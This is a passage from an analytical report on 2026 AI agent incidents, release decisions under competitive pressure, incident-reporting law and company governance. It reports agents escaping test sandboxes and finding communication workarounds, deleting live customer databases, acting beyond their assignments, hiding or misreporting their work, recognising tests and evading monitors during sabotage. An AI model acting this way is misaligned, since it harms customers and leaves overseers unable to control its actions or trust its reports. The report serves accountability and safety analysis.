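| Replit (customer's project) | Not published; the user noticed | The user was the person affected | Separate development and live databases |
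| PocketOS (customer's project) | Minutes | About ten minutes to alert Railway | 48 hours to undo any deletion |
| Hugging Face (developer's test) | About a week | Hugging Face already knew | Monitoring of all tests; no live internet |
| German wiki (OpenAI's agents) | Not published | Outside researchers published it first | Regular public reports |
| Medicare (internal agent) | Up to 54 days | 29 days | Website closed; wider monitoring |
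| Police tip (developer's test) | 81 days for both stages together | | No live internet in tests |

The difference between customers and developers is partly due to the kind of failure. A missing database stops a business from operating, while an agent that copies statistics or sends a strange message causes no obvious disruption. An agent that put wrong figures into a customer's accounts might also go unnoticed for months. Such failures rarely become public because the customer has to discover them and then choose to talk about them. Lemkin's and Crane's cases therefore don't show how quickly people usually notice the failures of deployed agents.

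### Whether the fixes held

OpenAI's first repair after the July crash lasted three days. Rebuilding the damaged service wiped the agents' message board, but the agents found another way to communicate. Scientific American also reports that OpenAI had revoked the passwords the agents were sharing. The agents still had a reason to seek workarounds after these measures, because training had rewarded them for getting around obstacles and the tests continued.

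OpenAI responded better when a model posted its work to GitHub. Before restoring access, the company replayed earlier situations and got some evidence that the fix worked.

Replit and Railway fixed their systems in ways that don't rely on the agent behaving differently. An agent without permission to alter the live database can't do so even if it ignores its instructions. Neither company has publicly reported the same failure again, but this is weak evidence that the fixes work, because customers may have had failures they didn't publicise.

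It is too early to judge the remedies from the autumn. By 5 December, eight weeks had passed since Anthropic announced the suspension of internet access. The Philadelphia police took longer than that to hear about the false tip, so a new failure in October could still be undiscovered.

The suspension also has a drawback, because a developer that tests a browsing agent only on recorded pages may miss faults that appear when websites change or refuse a request. If it then releases the agent, customers will be the first to see those faults. Anthropic describes the suspension as temporary, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that might make it safe to resume live testing. The software looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

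### Whether lessons spread

Publicity prompted other developers to look for similar problems. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed more than 141,000 security test runs and found incidents of its own. Meta later disclosed that one of its models had exploited a weakness at another company after a testing error gave the model internet access.

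Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that people were treating different failures as the same. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their test environment, so OpenAI needed a stronger barrier. Anthropic and its partner had mistakenly left their environment connected, so Anthropic needed to check that its barrier was in place. A developer that learned only that test environments can leak could easily fix the wrong problem.

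Lessons spread less well among the companies that supply software and storage. The widely reported Replit incident showed that an agent doing development work shouldn't be able to destroy live data. Nine months later, an agent from a different company destroyed live data through the service of a third company, Railway. Replit's fix had protected only its own customers. Railway had seen the need for an undo period on its website, but hadn't extended it to the route that agents were most likely to use.

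### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovering an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers four situations:

1. Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or injury.
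2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk by the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn of damage, from one incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

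No incident in the table is known to have killed or injured anybody. OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a potential loss-of-control "warning shot", but SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures somebody. The breach might fall under the fourth heading if the agents' message board counts as deception. The false police tip and the two deleted databases clearly fall outside the law. SB 53 can also penalise a developer for breaking its own published safety framework, but Not For Private Gain notes that the framework OpenAI wrote for this purpose largely covers models deployed outside the company.

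The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The accompanying code of practice sets deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The wiki incident doesn't fit any of these categories neatly. A deleted customer database might count as serious harm to property, but most agent errors, such as a wrong invoice or an afternoon of lost work, would not.

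These deadlines start only when the developer becomes aware of the incident. If a five-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August instead of 10 September. The limit would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach. It could also discourage developers from searching old records, because they would have to report any incident they found.

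Both laws also put the duty to report on the model's developer. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic had developed the model, Cursor had built the agent and Railway stored the data. Anthropic may well have learned about the deletion from Crane's public post. Customers get no prompt public warning under either law, because the EU reports go to authorities and California plans to publish only anonymised annual summaries. OpenAI's voluntary reports are more useful to customers in that respect, although OpenAI decides which cases to include.

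### Why counts are not rates

Anthropic's search found four cases in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. OpenAI published 19 cases after searching billions of runs, which is about one in 105 million if "billions" means two billion. Neither figure can be read as the chance of an agent misbehaving, and their similarity doesn't mean that the two companies' agents are equally safe.

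Most of those runs probably gave the agent no opportunity to affect anything outside the test. If, hypothetically, only 10,000 of Anthropic's transcripts came from environments connected to the internet by mistake, the rate in those environments would be one in 2,500. The rate also depends on what is counted, since one of the four cases involved four separate attacks on the same company. If a search finds only a tenth of the incidents, the true rate is ten times the measured rate.

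Public collections of incidents also depend on who publishes. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, 21 of them from the reports that Anthropic publishes with its new models. A developer that published nothing would have contributed none, so these counts don't show how often each developer's agents cause incidents. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry likewise rests on press reports, which exist largely because Crane wrote about his loss and many people read his account.

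Even a complete count of incidents would mislead a buyer who didn't know how many tasks each agent had run. Suppose one agent deletes data ten times in a million tasks and another twice in 10,000. The first has five times as many incidents, but the second is 20 times more likely to delete data on a given task. Cursor and Replit presumably know how many tasks their agents run, but a customer comparing them would also need to know what access the agents had and how many of the results anyone checked.

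Working out why an incident happened takes even more detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that investigators need to know which tools the agent used and what it wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI had both for the cryptocurrency case, so it could see that the model had doubted that it had permission but gone ahead anyway. Crane had only the agent's explanation afterwards, which listed the rules it had broken. An agent's explanation can be plausible but wrong, as when Replit's agent told Lemkin that his data was gone.

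## What release decisions show about competitive pressure

In theory, a developer has a reason to release an agent sooner when a rival is close behind. It is harder to tell whether any developer has done so, because companies seldom explain how they choose release dates. The best clues are what employees have told journalists, delays that companies have announced, and the wording of companies' published safety frameworks, which set out the tests a model must pass and the safeguards that must be in place before release.

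### What would count as evidence

Launches that fall close together are weak evidence of competitive pressure, because AI companies launch so many products. Suppose a developer has four rivals, each of which releases something every six weeks, and all five companies choose their dates independently. About half of the developer's launches would still fall within three days of a rival's.

Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, had been working with OpenAI's model since 26 October, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI was therefore already preparing the release two weeks before Anthropic's launch, though it might have moved the date by a few days in response.

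Shorter testing would be better evidence, provided that companies tested for less time when a rival was about to launch than they otherwise did. An internal message citing a rival's plans as the reason for a release date would be stronger still. If a company's rules let it relax its safeguards when a competitor does, the company evidently expects pressure, but it may never have given in to it. If a company released a model that had failed a required test, it would have broken its own rules, but the reason might have been revenue or a promise to customers rather than competition.

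### Less time for testing

The most specific account concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In September 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to launch ahead of Google and that safety staff had nine days for their tests. The newspaper also reported that a further analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasiveness. OpenAI had already told The Washington Post that the launch was stressful for its teams but that the company hadn't cut corners.

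The GPT-4o case involved a rival's event, a short testing period and a fault that longer testing might have caught. However, the account relies on unnamed employees, and GPT-4o was mainly a chat model, so most of its mistakes were confined to the conversation.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to assess new models, down from months. Testing of GPT-4 had lasted six months before its release in 2023, and one tester said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a newer model. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. METR, which had about three weeks to test o3, called that a relatively short time.

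Both explanations could be right. If software cuts a ten-day test to one day, a company can run the same tests in less time. But automation mostly speeds up tests that somebody has already designed. It helps testers less in finding a fault that nobody has thought of, which seems to have taken two months with GPT-4.

SecureBio had 22 days between first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and its release, about as long as METR had with o3. Two groups testing different things can't establish a trend, but there is no sign here that outside testers' time kept shrinking after 2025. The three weeks also gave OpenAI time to change the model in response to a finding. One of SecureBio's tests asks an agent to evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, while earlier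 models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. SecureBio received updated launch candidates on 6 November, a week before its final report.

### Rules that mention rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy already had a similar provision in a footnote.

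The argument for such a clause is that one firm's caution may achieve very little. If a careless rival already sells a model that helps people attack computer networks, criminals will use that model, and OpenAI's safeguards will inconvenience honest customers without stopping the attacks. This makes some sense for deliberate misuse, because attackers can choose the least protected model, but it makes no sense for scope violations. An agent that deletes databases harms the customers who use it, even if a rival's agent already does the same to other customers.

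OpenAI does not seem to have relied on the clause when it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. In its two announcements about the model's safety, OpenAI justified the release by citing the model's own safeguards and did not mention a competitor's.

Anthropic changed its rules more substantially. It had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to make them safe. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, replaced this with a weaker commitment and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. TIME reported that the company would still delay development if it believed that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

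Anthropic's main argument was that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may become less safe. It also said that it is hard to tell when a model has become dangerous, that governments were not interested in regulation, and that some safeguards were too demanding for any company to implement alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

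By its own account, Anthropic is at least one company whose rules changed because of competition. This doesn't show that it released any particular model sooner. A company that wants to drop an inconvenient promise also has a reason to blame its rivals, although Anthropic had little to gain from admitting that rivals influenced its safety policy.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, is the closest case to a developer breaking its own rules, though whether it did so is disputed. OpenAI launched the model on 5 February 2026, within minutes of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had released it without them. If so, OpenAI may also have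 violated California's SB 53, which allows penalties for such a breach.

OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, which it didn't believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do. Even if the Midas Project reads the framework correctly, the missing safeguards may have had nothing to do with Anthropic. The two launches, minutes apart, were probably not a coincidence, but a company can move a launch by a few hours without giving up any testing.

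### Dots and Muse

Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots are personal agents for the general public, and Muse came first. CNA reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half. That puts the start of sign-ups in early September. OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September, within a week of Muse's surge in popularity.

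DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, could also explain the timing, which looks like a reaction to Muse. Gangwar (2026) mentions in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the conference was also on 29 September. Companies book conferences months ahead, so OpenAI would have wanted something to announce that day whether or not Muse was popular. On the day of the launch, OpenAI (2026) also added an appendix about Dots to GPT-6 Astra's system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests. The appendix describes Dots as always-on agents built on existing abilities and powered by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI didn't have to train a new model for them, but it probably still couldn't have designed, tested and documented the product in a week. If Muse had an effect, it more likely influenced what OpenAI chose to announce than when the work began.

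OpenAI also released Dots in stages. Fortune reported that it offered them first to customers on more expensive plans and opened them to those paying $20 a month 64 days later, on 2 December. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects. If OpenAI had cared only about matching Muse, it would probably have opened them to everybody in September. But always-on agents are expensive to run, so it may have started with the more expensive plans more because of computing costs than out of caution.

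Customers of Dots got an agent built on a model with some known weaknesses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported on 3 September that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorisation better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but was harder to monitor. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI added automatic monitoring to all external use of the model with tools, which should include Dots.

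Two days earlier, OpenAI had warned that these safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. Customers using ChatGPT or Codex might then have to review the paused action before the agent could continue. An agent that is always on seems especially likely to trigger such pauses. The monitoring makes an early release safer, partly by giving customers more to supervise.

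### Pausing after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI slowed down several times in the summer and autumn of 2026, which is hard to explain if rivals alone determine its schedule.

| Date in 2026 | Decision or report |
|---|---|
| After the July breach | OpenAI pauses some frontier training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Axios reports that OpenAI is slowing GPT-6 Astra's development and release |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run |
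| 2 September | Fortune reports that Anthropic has paused some training |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI paused training after its agents breached Hugging Face. It used the time to isolate its training systems better and extend its monitoring. It then resumed smaller work under stricter controls, but held back larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. It was still holding back some small experimental runs in September.

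OpenAI had strong reasons to pause, because the agents had also broken into its own systems. Its share of the harm (f in the earlier release condition) was therefore much larger than it would have been if a customer's agent had misbehaved. A firm under heavy competitive pressure could make the same choice, so the pause is only modest evidence that the pressure is weak.

The delay to GPT-6 Astra, which hadn't taken part in the Hugging Face breach, had a different cause. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's framework required the company to slow the model's development until it had suitable safeguards. The framework seems to have worked as intended in this case, because a dangerous capability led to a delay. However, OpenAI wrote the rule, ran most of the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

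Who asked for the delay also matters. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans. In June 2026, by contrast, limits on release came at the US government's request. Those limits are weak evidence of how firms behave under competition, because a firm that refuses a government's request risks losing more than a few weeks' sales. A government can also ask several firms to wait, so that none falls behind the others.

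The published results suggest that GPT-6 Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests designed to tempt a model into attacking the systems around it, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, Astra got about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But these tests don't compare Astra before and after the delay, so it's unclear how much the extra weeks contributed.

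OpenAI had held back, but its rivals weren't obviously slowing down in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' "breakneck pace" of releases.

Anthropic changed course within two weeks of Axios' report. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had paused some of its own training by 2 September. It had dropped the broad pledge to pause from its policy in February, so a company can evidently show restraint without that promise. Anthropic had also just discovered unauthorised access by its own models, which gave it much the same reason to stop as OpenAI had.

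### The model OpenAI withheld

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar, summarising The Wall Street Journal, writes that the model acted beyond its assignment without asking, including through other companies' tools and services, and sometimes hid what it had or hadn't done.

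Both faults would have made the model harder to supervise. Suppose a user asks an agent to correct addresses in a customer database, and the agent also emails the customers to confirm the changes. An honest report would mention the emails, so the user could apologise to the customers and tell the agent not to email them next time. If the agent reports only the corrected addresses, the user checks those, finds them right and approves the work without learning about the emails.

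The faults may have come with an improvement that customers wanted. OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 to be much better at completing tasks without human help. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A product team looking only at completed tasks might have considered the model ready for release.

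OpenAI's decision to hold back its agent is the best evidence that a developer will delay a more capable agent for the sake of reliability. The company had planned to announce the agent at a conference the next day and launch it in the following weeks. The agent's faults were also ordinary ones that developers in this market are expected to ignore, rather than dangerous capabilities such as building a weapon or attacking a power station.

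OpenAI's loss from withholding the model was probably modest, though. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna had come out the week before. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived 17 to 47 days after the planned October launch, depending on the day OpenAI had in mind. At the rate Zhang and his colleagues estimated, a developer that stopped releasing models would lose 9% to 24% of its market share in that time. OpenAI hadn't stopped releasing models, so its loss should have been smaller.

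Releasing GPT-6.1 would also have been unusually risky for OpenAI. Reports of misbehaving agents had been in the news all summer, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. If customers' agents had exceeded their instructions in October, the company would have had to explain why it had ignored its own researchers. OpenAI might have released the model in a quieter year, or if its newest released model had been six months old.

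Outside researchers welcomed the decision but wanted more information. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He found it peculiar that anybody would debate whether to sell such a product. He also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't published enough to tell how likely the model was to cause harm. Without a failure rate, outsiders can't tell how strict OpenAI's standard was or how far GPT-6.1 fell short of it.

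### What had changed by GPT-6.2

OpenAI said it would focus on making future models safer, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after withholding GPT-6.1. The published results suggest it had made progress on one of the two faults, but not clearly on the other.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI found that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what people want, and particularly on tests of agents' work. This is reassuring about scope violations, because GPT-6 Astra had been good enough to release. But the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The system card has a separate page on "blocker deception", which is apparently the same fault.

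OpenAI withheld a model partly because it reported its work inaccurately. Seven weeks later, the company released another that reported its work less accurately than the model already on sale. An agent that adds up 40 invoices, for example, may be unable to open three of them. If it gives the total without saying so, the user gets a wrong figure that looks complete. A reviewer is unlikely to catch the error because they have no particular reason to open the invoices.

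That doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI lowered its standard. GPT-6.1 may have concealed its actions far more often, or it may have hidden unauthorised actions, which is worse than failing to mention an obstacle. The results compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so they don't show how much better GPT-6.2 is than GPT-6.1, the model OpenAI withheld.

GPT-6.2 was also harder to check because it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at getting around monitors that read its written reasoning. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford had warned after the September decision that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not remove the cause. It is harder to tell whether the cause remains if the model can recognise a test, because it may behave well only when it detects signs of one. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic and concludes from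 the unchanged scores that OpenAI is losing ground, because its tests become less trustworthy as its models improve.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra but released GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers Terra and lists tests of whether it respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. The company seems to have judged each model separately, which is consistent with a real safety standard. Releasing Terra also gave OpenAI a new product in October while it withheld Astra.

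### Asking everyone to slow down

Before the summer's incidents became public, AI companies were already calling for a way to slow down together. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI proposed an international body that could coordinate a slowdown if safety work fell behind. Anthropic had made a similar statement the week before.

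On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for an immediate halt.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a situation in which each company does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone held back. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. Company leaders, who are best placed to know how much rivals matter, evidently thought they mattered a great deal. They also had an interest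 in saying so, because a company that blames competition doesn't have to justify its own decision to continue.

By late September, the companies were talking about slowing down and, to some extent, doing it. So when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, holding back a model seemed less of a competitive disadvantage than it had in July. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that the more companies discussed slowing down, the less change he saw. He wanted governments to set enforceable limits.

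On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more specific arrangement, The Next Web reported. AI developers would agree on a limit to how far their systems could exceed human ability, and raise it only when they had shown that their safeguards were adequate. If every developer had to wait, a firm that tested for longer would lose fewer customers to its rivals. In the earlier invented example, a rival raised the cost of a month's delay from $20m to $60m. If a shared limit removed the extra $40m, even the developer that bears 30% of the harm would choose to wait.

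An agreement like this needs a measurement that every company accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A lower perplexity means better prediction. It is one divided by the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. For example, if the model gave two such words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the average is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had better safeguards.

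Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

That last objection is especially serious for agents. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at using a browser or fixing code without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could stay within a limit on perplexity and still build far more capable agents. This kind of training also rewarded some of OpenAI's agents for working around obstacles. The limit could therefore encourage the training most likely to produce scope violations.

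Even a good measure of capability wouldn't test reliability. An agent could be well below the limit and still leave unreadable invoices out of its report. The proposal might give developers more time to fix such faults, but it wouldn't require them to.

### How much rivals explain

A company can get some credit for announcing that it has withheld a model for safety reasons, but it has no reason to announce that it cut a month of testing. Outsiders hear about the cut only if an employee talks to a journalist. One well-publicised delay and two leaked accounts of hurried tests are therefore weak evidence of how often either happens.

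A company's own deadlines, such as a conference date or a promise to investors, can also shorten testing, even if no rival is about to launch. For Dots, a conference explains the release date at least as well as Muse does. A convincing study would compare many releases, with and without a rival's launch approaching, and measure how long each model was tested and how many faults surfaced after release. It would also need developers' original planned release dates, which they rarely publish.

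Competition very likely influences developers' policies, because Anthropic gave it as a reason for changing one of its policies and OpenAI wrote it into one of its own. It probably shortened testing at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, although the evidence comes mostly from unnamed employees and the company disputes that it tested less carefully. The evidence that a rival led a developer to release an agent earlier is weak. No public document shows that Muse changed the release date of Dots, or that Anthropic's November launch changed that of GPT-6.2.

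The delays in 2026 rule out the strongest version of the argument, that competition makes it impossible for any developer to wait. OpenAI slowed down in August while Anthropic was saying it had no need to, so OpenAI wasn't simply following its rivals. But OpenAI slowed down after its own agents had embarrassed it and when Astra was close to release, and it had three other new models to sell when it withheld GPT-6.1. Waiting would be harder for a developer with an ageing product, no recent scandal and a rival's launch a week away. No developer in that position has yet announced that it is holding back an agent because the agent misreports its work.

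## Who pays for supervision and who decides on release

A developer under pressure from a rival can still delay releasing an agent if someone at the company has the authority to insist and the company can afford the delay. Firms that buy agents also need a reviewer who can refuse to approve work she hasn't had time to read. Both kinds of firm find it easier to reward people for producing things than for delaying them.

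### Who can stop a release

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's risk assessment and release plan are adequate, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems pose unavoidable risks and Anthropic's adds relatively little. Requiring extra approval here is sensible because competition makes that argument tempting. But an agent that misreports its work would probably never trigger the rule.

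Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a group of safety staff advises, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. The details may have changed since then. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. At both companies, the executives who decide whether a model is ready are also accountable for its sales.

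Sharma, who helps write international AI standards, argues that the authority to pause is worth little without money to sustain the pause and consequences for anyone who bypasses it. He suggests that before approving a launch, boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of what a 90-day pause in releases would cost. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had revenue of $16.8bn in the third quarter of 2026 and $131bn in cash. At the rate Zhang and colleagues estimated for a developer that stops releasing models, Anthropic would lose about 41% of its market share by the end of the 90 days. The loss would average about 22% over the period, which would reduce revenue by $3.7bn if the market didn't grow. That is less than 3% of Anthropic's cash, and the rate probably overstates how quickly large customers leave.

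Anthropic could therefore withstand one delay, but a slow year would be harder. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800bn. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives $417bn for future computing and infrastructure leases alone. Anthropic presumably owes most of this money whether or not its next model is ready.

### Shareholders without much of a vote

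Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, raising a record $81.3bn, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Shareholders can usually pressure a company by voting out its directors, but Anthropic's public shareholders can't.

Anthropic's seven co-founders own a company that holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. Another special share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested, so they should have no personal reason to prefer an early launch.

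The trust is meant to fill a gap in the law. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form lets directors consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, contrasts this form with Twitter's. Twitter's directors would have had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer because of their duty to shareholders, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

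This protection has limits. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and regards the trust as a body more for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Its four current members are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. An outside investor who thinks Anthropic has broken the trust agreement can sue to enforce it only after holding at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year. The stock market briefly valued the company at more than $2tn, so such a stake would probably cost over $100bn.

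Shareholders who can't vote can still sell, and the people running Anthropic have a great deal of money in its shares. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) gives an opening price of $111.50, which made each co-founder's stake of about 240 million shares worth almost $27bn. A 10% fall would cost each of them $2.7bn on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which reduces each founder's personal loss to about $535m, but a founder who wants to fund charities also has a reason to want a high price.

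Owning shares can be a reason to delay a release, since a serious breach could lower the share price more than a late model would. But investors see a missed launch immediately, while they may never hear about millions of hours that customers spend checking an agent. The flotation does little to threaten the founders' control, but it gives them and their staff the share price as a daily measure of success, and that measure leaves out most of the supervision burden.

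Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. The evidence on how Anthropic would respond is mixed. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the company won't slow development of its most advanced models unless the rest of the industry does too. But Anthropic paused some training in September, just after its own models had caused trouble.

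### Staff who object

Employees often know about an agent's faults before anyone outside the company does. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it to satisfy monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also said they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

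OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It added that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The Hugging Face breach supports that point because it involved unreleased models.

The report is good evidence that serious disagreement exists inside both companies. It can't show how common the objectors' view is, because the sources are unnamed and worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. The companies had also not released the models it describes, so the objectors had not yet been overruled on release.

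In the best-known case of staff saying they suffered for their views, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees around the end of September 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on investigating the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

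Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports the reasons each of them says OpenAI gave:

- **Korbak** says the company told him, verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- **Wang** says the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she says she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.
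- **Balesni** says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets. He denies it, in a post quoted by NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired all broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with outside evaluators. The company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). A research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included keeping outside evaluators inside the company and preserving its ability to monitor its models.

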